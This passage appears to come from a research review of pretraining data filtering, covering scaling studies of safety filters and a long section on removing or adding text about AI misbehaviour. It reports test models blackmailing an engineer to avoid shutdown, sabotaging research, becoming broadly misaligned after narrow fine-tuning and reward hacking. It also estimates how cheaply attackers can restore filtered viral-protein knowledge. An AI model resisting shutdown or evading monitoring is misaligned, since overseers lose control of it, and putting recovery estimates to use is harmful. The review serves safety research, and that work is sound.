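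Roland and colleagues report a compute ratio, the share of its training that the unfiltered model needed to reach the filtered model's loss. A ratio of 0.6 on a subject means that the filtered model does only as well there as the unfiltered model did 60% of the way through training. As models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the ratio fell on the subjects the filter removed and stayed roughly level on general text and virology, which it kept. The ratio compares points within the training of a single model, whereas Rathi and Radford compare models of different sizes, so the two sets of numbers can't be compared directly.

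Roland and colleagues suggest that the trend arises because a small model improves on nuclear physics papers mostly by learning ordinary English and the general habits of scientific prose, which it can pick up from other text. A large model has already learned those things, so more of its remaining improvement has to come from the physics, which a filter can keep out of the training data. The team trained three models at each size up to 800 million parameters but only one each at 2 billion and 5 billion.

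Larger filtered models can know more about the filtered subject than smaller ones even as the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the filtered models' medical loss kept falling with size, but more slowly than the unfiltered models' loss. A developer worried about a fixed level of danger, such as the ability to help with a particular weapon, would need to know at what scale a filtered model reaches that level, which the slowdown doesn't show.

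### What happened in the protein models?

Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as chatbots learn from sequences of words. Biologists use them to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. These predictions could also help someone design a more dangerous virus. Developers usually release the models with open weights, and some already remove viral data before training.

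In October 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and elsewhere published *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained models of five sizes to fill in hidden amino acids. The narrowest of their four filters removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans. The widest removed all viral proteins and any close relatives of them found in other organisms, which together made up 4.8% of the database. At 3 billion parameters, they trained models only on unfiltered data and on data from the two widest filters.

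The mutation test measured the rank correlation between the models' predictions and laboratory measurements, where 1 is perfect agreement. From 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the unfiltered model's correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196. When a filter removed all viral proteins from the training data, it rose by 0.071, or 36% as much (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%). On other proteins, both models' correlations rose by about 0.23. As the models grew, the filtered ones also fell further behind at predicting which distant parts of a viral protein touch when it folds.

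These averages hide large differences between viruses. Among virus families with enough test sequences, retroviruses, which include HIV, accounted for about 77.5% of the increase in loss at 3 billion parameters. On the mutation test, they were the only family for which the researchers could be confident that filtering made predictions worse. For the family that includes influenza, the correlation dropped by only 0.018. The unfiltered model was best at retroviruses, so its performance had the furthest to fall there. An average effect that grows with model size may therefore be a poor guide to the effect on the virus a developer is most worried about.

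The effect of filtering also depends on the amount of training. At both 650 million and 3 billion parameters, the loss caused by filtering was still growing when training stopped at 150,000 steps, so a short trial would have underestimated the final effect. The original models of this design were trained for 500,000 steps. The researchers trained only one model per setting, so the steady trend across sizes is more convincing than the difference between any two neighbouring sizes.

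### Do larger models cost more to restore?

The protein researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the withheld viral sequences until they matched unfiltered models of the same size. The computation needed to restore the ability to fill in viral proteins rose steeply:

| Parameters | Computation to recover (10<sup>18</sup> operations) |
|---|---|
| 35 million | Below 0.04 |
| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 |
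| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 |
| 3 billion | 14 to 24 |

Even the most expensive recovery took 12 to 20 H100-hours, or $47 to $79 at $4 an hour. That is less than 0.5% of the computation used to pretrain the model. This price excludes the work of finding the data, but most protein sequences are public. Recovery slightly worsened performance on other proteins.

If the cost kept rising in proportion to the number of parameters, restoring a trillion-parameter model would cost roughly $16,000 to $26,000. This is a long extrapolation from small models of a different kind, but it suggests that rising computing costs alone would not stop a well-funded attacker.

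An attacker might not need the withheld data to recover part of the ability. When the researchers fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, its average correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214. This closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's score before fine-tuning. The same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed 0.091 ahead.

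Rathi and Radford seem to disagree with the protein study about how recovery changes with model size. They found that larger models needed less fine-tuning to recover, as a share of pretraining, while the protein study found that larger models needed more. The larger protein models needed more because filtering left them further behind, and their faster learning didn't make up for the gap.

Part of the disagreement may come from measuring the fine-tuning needed for recovery as a share of pretraining. The protein models all trained on the same number of tokens, while Rathi and Radford trained their largest model on about 30 times as many as their smallest. If the fine-tuning tokens needed for recovery had tripled over that range, their share of pretraining would still have fallen to a tenth of its value for the smallest model. Larger models could therefore need more fine-tuning tokens in both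 studies, even though the share trends in opposite directions.

The protein trend is also less certain for the largest model, which used 4.1 times as much computation per token as the 650-million-parameter one. Dividing the computation it needed for recovery by 4.1, to compare the models by tokens, gives a range of 3.4 to 5.9, which contains the smaller model's range of 4.1 to 4.6. The number of tokens needed clearly rose between 150 million and 650 million parameters, but it may not have risen after that.

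Roland and colleagues instead used a fixed attack, fine-tuning every model on about half a million tokens from each removed subject. This restored less in larger models. But the full training sets for larger models contained far more text on each subject, so half a million tokens was about 22% of that text for the smallest model and only 0.2% for the largest. The test fairly represents an attacker with a small, fixed collection of documents, but it doesn't show what someone with a large collection could do.

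The protein researchers also estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. But that figure is the price of the longest attack O'Brien and colleagues ran, which restored only some of the missing knowledge, and the cost of restoring all of it is unknown.

### How far can the trend be extended?

Kimi K3.1 Pro has roughly 3 trillion parameters, about 600 times as many as the largest model in any of these ladders. Rathi and Radford warn that filtering, after becoming more effective as models grow, could become less effective at still larger sizes. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses, or from a few supplied in its prompt.

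None of the ladders can rule this out, because their models may all be too small for the reversal to have begun. Rathi and Radford's ladder offers some reassurance, because their document classifier left many medical passages in the corpus, yet filtering with it still became more effective as models grew to 1.8 billion parameters. But that result is for average loss on medical text, and a rare, self-contained piece of hazardous knowledge might behave differently.

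### Does the best filter stay the best?

Even if filtering works at every size, a small model could still lead a researcher to choose the wrong filter. Most of the evidence on this comes from research on general ability. In *DataDecide*, researchers trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on 25 different corpora. Results at 150 million parameters predicted which of two corpora would produce the better model at 1 billion about 80% of the time. Extrapolating a curve from several smaller sizes was no more accurate for the same amount of computation.

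An accuracy of 80% is useful for discarding bad options but less useful for choosing among good ones, because the order of two options is hardest to predict when they perform similarly. The corpora in *DataDecide* also differed from each other much more than the datasets produced by two versions of a bioweapons filter would.

Researchers usually compare datasets by training a small model on each with the same settings, but the best settings depend on the data. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that a small change in the settings could reverse which dataset looked better. Developers tune the settings of their large models, so a useful comparison would use the best settings for each dataset. Since tuning every small model is expensive, Wang and colleagues propose training small models with a much lower learning rate, meaning smaller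 adjustments to the parameters at each step. Across 23 ways of preparing data, small models trained this way were considerably better at predicting the results of tuned large ones.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) show in *Small-Scale Experiments* that small models are more sensitive to their settings than larger ones. They trained models with randomly chosen settings and counted how many came within 0.1 bits per character of the best possible loss. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% did, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings per model size, the losses followed no recognisable scaling trend. With 256, the trend was clear and predicted the loss of a model with 268 million parameters well.

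This much tuning is practical for the smallest models in a ladder. By their count, one run at 1 billion parameters takes as much computation as 65,536 runs at 4 million, so trying 256 settings at the smallest size would use only 0.4% of that computation. A researcher could tune the settings separately for dozens of filters. But models this small score too close to the minimum on any test of hazardous knowledge to show differences between filters, so only their losses would be informative.

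Long extrapolations can still be unreliable after tuning. Lourie and colleagues tested two designs, which rescale the network's internal numbers either before or after each main computation. Rescaling before was better at the sizes they trained. When they extended the curves to much larger models, which design did better depended on an assumption about the loss at which each would level off. Rescaling before stayed better if both designs levelled off at the same loss, but rescaling after eventually did better if each had its own limit.

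If two filters let through different amounts of virology, the models trained on their output should approach different minimum losses on virology text as they grow. A researcher therefore can't assume that the two loss curves will level off at the same value, and has to estimate where each one will. Small errors in those estimates could change which filter is predicted to work better in large models.

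### What do the ladders show about rival safety filters?

Some large differences between safety filters seem to hold as models get larger. Rathi and Radford found token filtering more effective than document filtering at every size they tried. They also trained series of models of increasing size, up to 521 million parameters, on data filtered by successive versions of their classifier, with each version set to remove 20% of all tokens. The more accurate classifiers generally made better filters. By contrast, the classifier that Chen and colleagues found most accurate on artificial documents did not lead to a useful filter. Rathi and Radford tested their classifiers on real web pages, which may explain the difference.

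Other differences grow with size. Rathi and Radford trained some token classifiers on coarse labels that gave each token the label of its whole sentence or document. These filters were only slightly worse than one based on token-level labels, but they fell further behind as the models grew. A researcher who tested only the smallest size might have concluded that coarse labels were good enough.

Delaying a filter until 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective, measured by compute slowdown, in models of up to 521 million parameters. A trial that filters only the midtraining data may therefore underestimate how well a pretraining filter works.

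None of these comparisons tests whether the better of two similar filters on a small model is also better on a large one, which is what an automated search would most often need to know. *Deep Ignorance* compares four filters, but only on models of the same size.

### Why doesn't equal loss mean equal ability?

Lourie and colleagues rely on an earlier finding that models trained on the same data have about the same abilities whenever they have the same loss, even if their sizes and designs differ. A researcher can therefore improve a model's design by tracking only the loss. Lourie and colleagues restrict their method to research on models and warn that research on data probably needs different techniques, because the same loss no longer implies the same abilities when the data changes.

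Two models trained on the same data to the same average loss have usually learned roughly the same mixture of things. Filtering deliberately changes that mixture, so a filtered model can match an unfiltered one on average loss and still know much less about the filtered subject. Suppose virology makes up 0.1% of the test text, and filtering raises the loss on virology by 1. This adds 0.001 to the average loss. The filtered model also spends slightly more of its training on other subjects, and if its loss on them falls by about 0.001, the two models end up with the same average loss.

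Measuring the loss on virology separately would reveal the difference, and all three ladders do something like this for their own subjects. But models trained on different data aren't equivalent just because they have the same loss on a subject. A large filtered model may predict medical prose fairly well because it is good at grammar and general science, while a small unfiltered model may reach the same loss because it has seen common medical phrases many times. The small model might know more medicine, and the large one might be better at using a medical textbook.

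The compute slowdown depends on this kind of match. Rathi and Radford's largest model with token removal predicts medical text about as well as a tiny unfiltered model would, but the two may not be equally able to answer a patient's question or to learn medicine later. Roland and colleagues also measured only loss, and they acknowledge that loss may not give a complete picture.

A safer approach is to check the link between loss and ability separately for each kind of filter. A researcher could plot exam scores against medical loss for models trained with several filters. If the points fell on one line, loss would be a reasonable substitute for the exam within the range tested. If each filter's points fell on a different line, picking the filter with the highest loss could be a mistake.

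### Does the best threshold stay the same?

The clearest evidence that the best threshold can change comes from quality filters. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They made five filtered versions, which kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of the text. They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on each version, repeating the text as needed.

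Unfiltered text gave the worst results with little computation, but it beat all five filters for models with at least 330 million parameters and enough training. The smallest model showed no sign that unfiltered text would ever overtake the four looser filters. A researcher who tested only that model would have recommended filtering, which would have been wrong for a large model with plenty of computation.

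One reason is that a strict filter leaves little to learn from. The strictest one left only about 14 million tokens, which the models had to read over and over. Another is that large models can learn from surprisingly bad text. Mohri and colleagues added web documents with the words in random order, up to eight times the amount of the original text. This harmed the smallest model, but a model with 330 million parameters eventually did better with the scrambled text than without it, except at the largest amount. Scrambled text still shows which words appear near each other, such as "Paris" and "France" in a sentence about the capital of France.

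Mohri and colleagues explain the effect of size with a simple mathematical model. Suppose the text contains several unrelated tasks and the model can represent only *r* independent patterns. Its lowest possible error is

σ²<sub>*r*+1</sub> + σ²<sub>*r*+2</sub> + … + noise

where the σ values measure how much each pattern matters, from the most important to the least. A small model must leave out some patterns, so junk can crowd out useful ones. Once *r* is large enough to cover every pattern, only the noise remains and the junk does no harm.

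The crossing point is still far away for a real corpus. They estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl collection would start to beat filtering it with RefinedWeb, a commonly used set of filters, at about 10<sup>30</sup> operations, some 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current pretraining runs.

The main finding, that training on unfiltered data eventually works best, does not carry over to safety. Mohri and colleagues judged each dataset by how well it taught the model general text. A safety filter removes documents because the model would learn from them, so evidence that large models learn more from discarded text is a reason to keep filtering. It also suggests that small amounts of hazardous text missed by a loose filter, even if badly garbled, could affect a large model more than a small one.

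Part of the finding does apply to the harmless documents a safety filter removes by mistake. As computation grows faster than the supply of text, each of those documents becomes more valuable, which favours a looser threshold. The effect should be much smaller than in Mohri and colleagues' experiments, because their filters removed about half the corpus or more, while the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed less than a tenth. It would mainly affect subjects such as ordinary virology, where text is limited and most of the mistakes occur.

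Testing on a small model can also make filtering look better for general ability than it would in a large one. In the 254-million-parameter experiment by Shilov and colleagues, removing biology from the training data improved the model's general knowledge. If the improvement came from freeing limited capacity, as the mathematical model suggests, a larger model with capacity to spare would gain less from the same filter.

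Evidence from safety filters themselves suggests using stricter thresholds for larger models. Rathi and Radford's low thresholds worked better in larger models, though they reduced performance on other subjects to some extent. In the protein ladder, the widest filter removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest. At 650 million parameters, it raised viral loss by about 1.6 times as much (0.161 compared with 0.102), and its advantage grew with model size. Loss on non-viral proteins hardly changed.

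Proteins may be an unusually easy case, because viral sequences seem to contribute little to what a model learns about other proteins. Virology papers probably contribute more to what a language model learns about biology. The language-model ladders compared thresholds only up to 521 million parameters, so it is unclear whether catching more hazardous text or keeping more harmless text would matter more in a large model.

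Before committing to a filtering threshold, a researcher could check whether the best one changes with model size. For example, they could train models of 113, 224 and 521 million parameters at four thresholds each, defined by the share of text removed. At 20 tokens per parameter, all twelve runs together would take about 41% of the compute for one 1.8-billion-parameter model. At each size, the researcher would choose the strictest threshold that kept the loss on neighbouring subjects within a fixed limit, such as a 5% compute penalty. If the chosen threshold rose or fell steadily with model size, using the small models' threshold unchanged on a large model would probably be a mistake.

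## Is text about AI misbehaviour an easier target for automation than hazardous knowledge?

The scaling ladders all tested whether a filter could keep a model from learning a subject, such as medicine or viral proteins. Removing text about AI misbehaviour is meant instead to change how a model behaves. This research is easier to automate in some ways, because nobody has to handle weapons material and models with 6.9 billion parameters show a large effect. But behaviour is harder to measure than knowledge, and in the main experiment in this area, adding text worked much better than removing it.

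### Why would a model copy the AIs it reads about?

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text about many kinds of people and characters. If a passage introduces a pirate, the model must predict what a pirate would say next. When a developer later prompts it with "You are an AI assistant", it responds as it predicts an AI assistant would. Those predictions are based partly on the text about AI in its training data, much of which describes AI going wrong.

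Tice and colleagues call these expectations the alignment prior. They define it as the distribution of good and bad behaviours that a base model draws from when told to play a particular character. Self-fulfilling misalignment is a shift in this distribution towards bad behaviour, caused by gloomy text about AI. TurnTrout set out the idea in March 2025 in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*.

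Anthropic has used it to explain a well-known failure. In tests with fictional scenarios, several companies' models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues considered three explanations in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). The safety training might have rewarded such behaviour by accident, some other part of the training might have rewarded it, or the safety training might not have covered situations like this, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

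They think the last explanation is largely right. In a similar test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Training on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced misbehaviour, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. Training on a larger collection that also included documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

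Anthropic then announced that the original source of the blackmail was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. That claim goes further than the experiments support. *Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition*, a critical 2026 forum post, offers two other explanations. "Hyperstition" here means that writing about misaligned AI helps to create it. The model might have copied human blackmailers in fiction, casting itself as the disgruntled employee, or reinforcement learning might have given it a weak drive for power. Positive stories could have overwhelmed either tendency.

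A commenter replied that the stories' success is still evidence that pretraining matters. That seems right, but adding good examples can't show that the bad ones caused the problem. Showing that requires training a model without the bad examples.

### What happened when researchers removed the text?

Tice and colleagues compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models. One was trained on an unfiltered corpus, one on a filtered corpus, and two on the unfiltered corpus with about 1% of artificial documents added. These documents showed AIs behaving badly for one model and behaving well for the other.

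The filter was a blocklist that flagged any document containing one of about 220 terms, such as "HAL 9000", "OpenAI" or "large language models". It also flagged documents that combined a word for an intelligent entity, such as "robot", with a negative word, such as "kills" or "dangerous". The filter removed 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data, and the researchers filled the gap by repeating documents they had kept.

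They cared much more about recall than precision. They labelled 529 documents by hand and adjusted the list to try to catch all 230 that showed intelligent non-human entities in conflict with people. The list also flagged a podcast transcript that was mostly an advertisement for a networking course, because a guest briefly mentioned "genocidal conflict" with another intelligent species.

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the 4,174 questions used to measure behaviour. Each describes a situation and offers two actions, one of which would help an AI to gain power, avoid shutdown or pursue some other goal of its own. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. Claude based 2,671 questions on articles and podcasts about AI safety, and 1,503 on a textbook. The artificial documents covered only situations from the article questions,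 with about 2,800 good and 2,800 bad examples for each. The textbook questions therefore tested whether the effect spread to situations the documents didn't cover.

The table shows the share of questions on which each model chose the bad action. Post-training included fine-tuning on conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers. The post-trained models' scores come from tests whose prompts did not describe the AI's character.

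| Training data | Base model, articles | Base model, textbook | Post-trained, articles | Post-trained, textbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% | 34.9% | 29.2% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 21.7% | 30.8% | 24.6% |
| Unfiltered plus bad examples | 50.8% | 40.1% | 26.9% | 19.0% |
| Unfiltered plus good examples | 9.2% | 5.9% | 13.2% | 9.6% |
| Filtered plus good examples | 4.2% | 4.0% | 15.6% | 12.8% |

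Before post-training, filtering lowered the rate on the article questions by 14 percentage points, while adding good examples lowered it by 36. This supports the hypothesis, but guessing would score 50%, and the unfiltered model's score was not far from that. The unfiltered model also had the strongest tendency to choose an answer by its position. The researchers asked every question with the answers in both orders, so a model that chose only by position would score exactly 50%. If position decided a fifth of a model's answers, a true rate of 31% would be measured as about 35%. Random or position-based answers could therefore account for some of the filter's apparent benefit, though probably not all of it.

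The good examples also worked on the textbook questions, so the model had not simply memorised the right choices. But the same Claude model wrote both sets of questions, in the same format and on overlapping subjects. The models hardly differed on a standard personality test that measures traits such as agreeableness, which Tice and colleagues take as a sign that their documents have a fairly narrow effect.

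### Why did post-training change the ranking?

The model trained on bad examples was the worst of the five before post-training, but afterwards it did better than both the unfiltered and filtered models. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned what bad behaviour looks like may be easier to train out of it, as in the experiment with 4chan posts. This seems to depend on timing, because when the bad examples came only in midtraining, the rate after post-training was 44.6%, well above the unfiltered model's.

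An automated search that tested only base models would therefore have chosen the filter over the bad examples, which was the wrong choice for the finished assistant. It would also have overestimated the filter's benefit, because its lead over no filtering fell from 14 points in the base model to 4 in the finished assistant. Four points is about two standard errors by the reported figures, which measure variation between prompts. The researchers had the resources for only one training run per condition, so nobody knows how much of the difference is due to chance in training. The gap also depended on the prompt, and was almost 10 points when the prompt began "You are an AI assistant".

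Post-training can also do much more than it did here. Olmo 3 7B, an open model given a fuller version of the same post-training, chose the bad action 15.2% of the time without the artificial documents. Its pretraining was different too, so post-training may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result suggests that a developer with good post-training might gain less from changing the pretraining data.

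O'Brien, who also worked on this paper, later called the improvement from filtering "modest". He said that adding positive text worked so much better that the team did not make filtering a central recommendation. The table supports this account. When the training data included the positive text, filtering helped the base model a little, but after post-training the filtered version scored slightly worse than the unfiltered one.

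### Is it enough to act late in training?

Text about AI misbehaviour is mostly an easier target when the research involves adding text. Tice and colleagues added about 500 million tokens of good examples only during midtraining, which is about the last 9% of base training. The base model then chose the bad action on 6.0% of the article questions, compared with 9.2% for a model that saw ten times as many good examples throughout base training. Putting the same 500 million tokens into a short extra stage after midtraining lowered the rate to 0.9%.

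After post-training, the model that had seen good examples throughout did best, at 13.2%, compared with 15.2% for the extra stage and 24.2% for midtraining. By these figures, midtraining alone kept about half of the benefit. Midtraining kept about four fifths when the prompt described the AI as helpful, honest and harmless.

The extra stage used a billion tokens, half of them repeated from midtraining. That takes about 30 H100-hours on a model of this size, by the usual formula. Fine-tuning on 4 billion tokens of conversation takes about 115 more, and the last part of post-training took five hours on six newer B200 chips. A trial that starts from an existing checkpoint, including the post-training needed to get a meaningful score, therefore uses about 1% of the compute of a complete run.

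Good examples can be added late in training because they can change what a model predicts AI will do without making it forget anything. Filtering can't wait that long, because removing stories about evil robots from the midtraining data would not erase what the model had already learned from such stories in pretraining. Tice and colleagues filtered the data for both stages and did not report a model filtered only in midtraining.

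### How well does the effect last?

Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their finished models on another 728 million tokens of Python code and multiple-choice questions, and each model's rate of bad choices stayed about the same.

None of the pretraining data choices that Tice and colleagues tested consistently protected models against fine-tuning on bad advice. Earlier research had found that a model trained on a narrow kind of harmful answer can become malicious in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The team fine-tuned its models on dangerous medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Every model became broadly misaligned, including the filtered one and the one trained on good examples. After fine-tuning on risky financial advice, the model trained on good examples recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler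 of the world.

O'Brien reported that the team had since tried explaining misbehaviour away during midtraining, so that a few bad examples would not teach a model that it has a bad character. He called the results "modestly positive" but did not think the method was ready for production models.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in models of up to 110 billion parameters. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships, either by the rules of a charter or by the lowest price. They trained the largest model on 190 million tokens of documents about AIs that follow the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

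They then repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples, or 2%, changed to favour price over the charter. The model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation it could still state the rules and endorsed them about as often as before, so testing it only with questions about its values would have missed the change. Replacing the fine-tuning with reinforcement learning without written reasoning also removed most of the effect in another model.

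In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments on a small Claude model, by contrast, the benefits of documents about Claude's principles lasted through reinforcement learning. But that training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents. Baines and colleagues studied later training that was ambiguous or pushed the other way. They also cite work at OpenAI in which the effects of midtraining tended to disappear when the company trained models to reason. Both teams' results fit the view that such documents help good post-training but can't make up for bad post-training. The evidence concerns added text, so it doesn't show whether the effects of filtering would last any better.

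### How do the two targets compare?

The table compares the targets on the points that matter most to an automated search.

| | Hazardous knowledge | Text about AI misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Experts can identify the papers and facts | Depends on how a text portrays AI and on what counts as bad behaviour |
| Labels and tests | Need experts and careful handling | Language models can write them, and researchers can publish them |
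| Score | Questions with right answers | Choices in scenarios, which vary with the prompt and post-training |
| Small models | Exams on common subjects start to work at around 2 billion parameters | Clear effect at 6.9 billion, none at 4 billion in another experiment |
| Late trials | Can't show whether a filter keeps knowledge out | Work for adding text, untested for removing it |
| Side effects | Weaker knowledge of nearby science | Weaker understanding of AI and its risks |

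Text about AI misbehaviour is hard to define. *Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition* weakly favours removing stories about psychotic AIs such as Skynet, but supports keeping essays on why an AI with almost any goal might seek power. History books contain the same lesson, for example in accounts of the Spanish conquest of America. The post also raises the question of whether a filter should remove the history of horses, whose numbers fell when people no longer needed them. Experts cannot settle these questions by checking facts. The blocklist did not depend on the answers because it removed almost everything about AI, and ordinary technical terms such as "machine learning" were among its most common triggers.

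Labels and tests are much cheaper for text about AI misbehaviour than for hazardous knowledge. Tice and colleagues paid about $500 to generate roughly a billion tokens of artificial documents, while an early version of WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, cost more than $200,000. Tice and colleagues also gave their test questions to GPT-5.2 and found that the intended answers were clear. The model chose the bad action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would.

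The questions are so clear-cut that a leading model already scores close to zero on them, so they can't show whether a different filter would have improved it. As models become more capable, hazardous-knowledge tests become more informative but these questions become less so. Testing a leading model requires something like the blackmail scenario, in which the model acts on its own with tools, and the 6.9-billion-parameter models were too weak for that. Researchers running an automated search for filters would have to use one test on small models and assume that the result carries over to a different test on a large one.

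Validation loss lets researchers compare knowledge filters on tiny models, but it is little help in comparing filters for text about AI misbehaviour. A high loss on stories about treacherous AIs shows that a model wasn't trained on many of them, but not how it will behave. Examples of good AI behaviour often describe an AI that considers a harmful action and rejects it, so a model trained on them may predict text about misbehaviour very well.

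A low score is also weaker evidence that misbehaviour is gone than that knowledge is gone. Developers can check for missing knowledge by retraining the model on the subject, but a model that makes the right choice in 4,174 scenarios may still make the wrong one in another. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on situations resembling their test, which reduced misbehaviour on that test but not on their broader held-out measures. Training on conversations in which Claude advised people about ethical dilemmas matched that test result with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million, and also improved the broader measures.

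Experiments on small models can also give misleading results about which text works. Baines and colleagues found that their documents affected models with 12 billion or more parameters but had no effect on a 4-billion-parameter model at any of the three amounts they tried. Tice and colleagues found that fictional stories about kind and loyal AIs worked much less well than documents about specific high-stakes choices. They suspect that a 6.9-billion-parameter model may be too weak to apply the lesson of a gentle story to a very different situation. Kutasov and colleagues got good results from stories with more capable models and far fewer tokens. Their stories were also different, so model size may not explain the better results, but an agent experimenting only on 7-billion-parameter models would probably have stopped testing fiction.

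Behaviours may also scale differently from one another. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, measured how much training it took to correct several faults in models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For risky statements about the model's own dispositions, the computation needed grew roughly as *N*<sup>0.48</sup>, where *N* is the number of parameters, so a model ten times larger needed about three times as much. For false answers, the computation needed hardly changed. The growth also became steeper among the largest models, so a curve fitted to small models would underestimate the computation needed for large ones. Canale studied fine-tuning, not filtering, but a search that combined several kinds of misbehaviour into one score could run into similar differences in scaling.

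Choosing good examples to add looks easier to automate than filtering out either hazardous knowledge or text about misbehaviour. An agent could write a new set of documents, insert it after midtraining and test the result, and repeat this about a hundred times with the compute needed for one complete training run. Text about misbehaviour is easy to label, but each test of a filter takes a lot of compute, and the benefit after post-training may be too small to tell one filter from another.

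### Should developers remove discussion of AI risk?

The case for removal is simplest for fiction. A model learns to predict the characters in its training data, and an assistant probably gains little from learning to predict characters like Skynet. One commenter on *Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition* argued that if such text does make models dangerous, AI companies should filter it out rather than expect other people to stop writing it. TurnTrout similarly doesn't think pessimists should stop sharing their opinions, and he doubts that self-censorship would make a difference among trillions of other tokens.

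There are several arguments against removing the wider discussion. A very capable model could work out for itself that power is useful for most goals, just as it can work out how to cheat on a programming test. It would probably also have internet access, so it could find the missing ideas and learn that its developers had hidden them.

Filtering out text about AI misbehaviour could also make later training go wrong. Reinforcement learning sometimes rewards a model for exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored, which is known as reward hacking. A model that has never read about reward hacking may try it less often. But if it discovers the trick anyway, it has less context about what its developers wanted and may draw worse conclusions about what kind of system it is. The filtered model showed slight signs of this problem. Before post-training, it scored higher than the unfiltered model on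 traits such as narcissism and psychopathy, and its answers were closer to random. Tice and colleagues think it had learned little about how an AI system should behave.

People also use language models to study AI risk and to advise governments about it. A model that had read nothing on the subject would be worse at both. The filter lowered average performance on seven general tests by only about one percentage point, but none of those tests covered AI safety, so the effect on this work is unmeasured.

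Another worry is that filtering would mainly remove the harmless early signs of a problem. Cleaner data may stop a model that misbehaves because it is imitating a film, but if a model misbehaves because it has goals of its own and sees a way to achieve them, cleaner data might only make the problem harder to notice in small models.

On present evidence, the arguments against broadly removing text about AI misbehaviour are stronger, mainly because adding good examples achieves more and keeps discussion of the subject in the training data. It is still unclear whether to remove only fiction about evil AIs, because the blocklist removed stories, news and technical papers together, and the experiment can't show which of them caused the difference.

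Text about how developers test and monitor AI systems is a separate category. The concern is that a model would learn something useful for avoiding detection, whatever its character, and examples of AI behaving well would not remove that knowledge. Tice and colleagues think selective filtering may still make sense for this text. O'Brien raises the same question about detailed public reports on AI incidents, although he considers it unclear how much they would help a misaligned model. As a target for automation, this category is more like hazardous knowledge than science fiction. Someone could define it by subject and test a model's knowledge of it with factual questions, but would have to measure how much filtering it would hinder safety researchers who rely on the same knowledge.

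## Can automated tools for choosing data mixtures be used for safety?

A filter either keeps a document or removes it. Developers also decide how much of each kind of text a model will see, such as 60% web pages, 25% code and 15% scientific papers. These shares are called mixture weights. Developers already have software that proposes mixtures, tests them on small models and picks one for the large model. These steps are most of what an automated search for safety filters would have to do. Developers usually use the software to make models more capable. For safety, it looks poorly suited to limiting hazardous knowledge but better suited to reducing toxic language.

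### How RegMix chooses a mixture

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RegMix*, set out a method that much later work builds on. They tested it on 17 sources from the Pile, a public corpus that includes web pages, patents, emails and computer code. The method has four steps:

1. Draw 512 random mixtures and train a tiny model, with a million parameters, on a billion tokens of each.
2. Fit a regression, which predicts a model's loss from its mixture weights.
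3. Use the regression to predict the loss for a huge number of untried mixtures, and average the 100 with the best predictions. Checking a million mixtures takes less than ten seconds.
4. Train the large model on the result.

The method aimed to lower loss on web text, because that loss tracked ordinary benchmark scores more closely than loss on Wikipedia did. A regression built from decision trees predicted how 64 new mixtures would rank when used to train billion-parameter models, and the predicted ranking closely matched the real one (a rank correlation of 0.97). The 512 small training runs together took about 2% of the computation needed to train one of those larger models.

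The improvement was modest. A billion-parameter model trained on the automatically chosen mixture averaged 47.3% on 14 benchmarks, compared with 45.1% for weights chosen by people and 46.8% for web text alone.

An older method, DoReMi, dates from 2023. It trains one small model for a long time and keeps raising the weights of the sources on which that model lags furthest behind a reference model. Liu and colleagues matched or beat it with a tenth of the computation. Data-mixing laws, another early approach, use a formula in place of the decision trees, such as

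loss = *c* + exp(*a*₁*w*₁ + *a*₂*w*₂ + …)

where each *w* is the weight of one source and the other letters are constants fitted to the trials. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) reviews later versions that add the size of the model and the amount of data.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

It is hard to say which current method is strongest. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field but gives no ranking, because each study uses its own corpus, models and tests.

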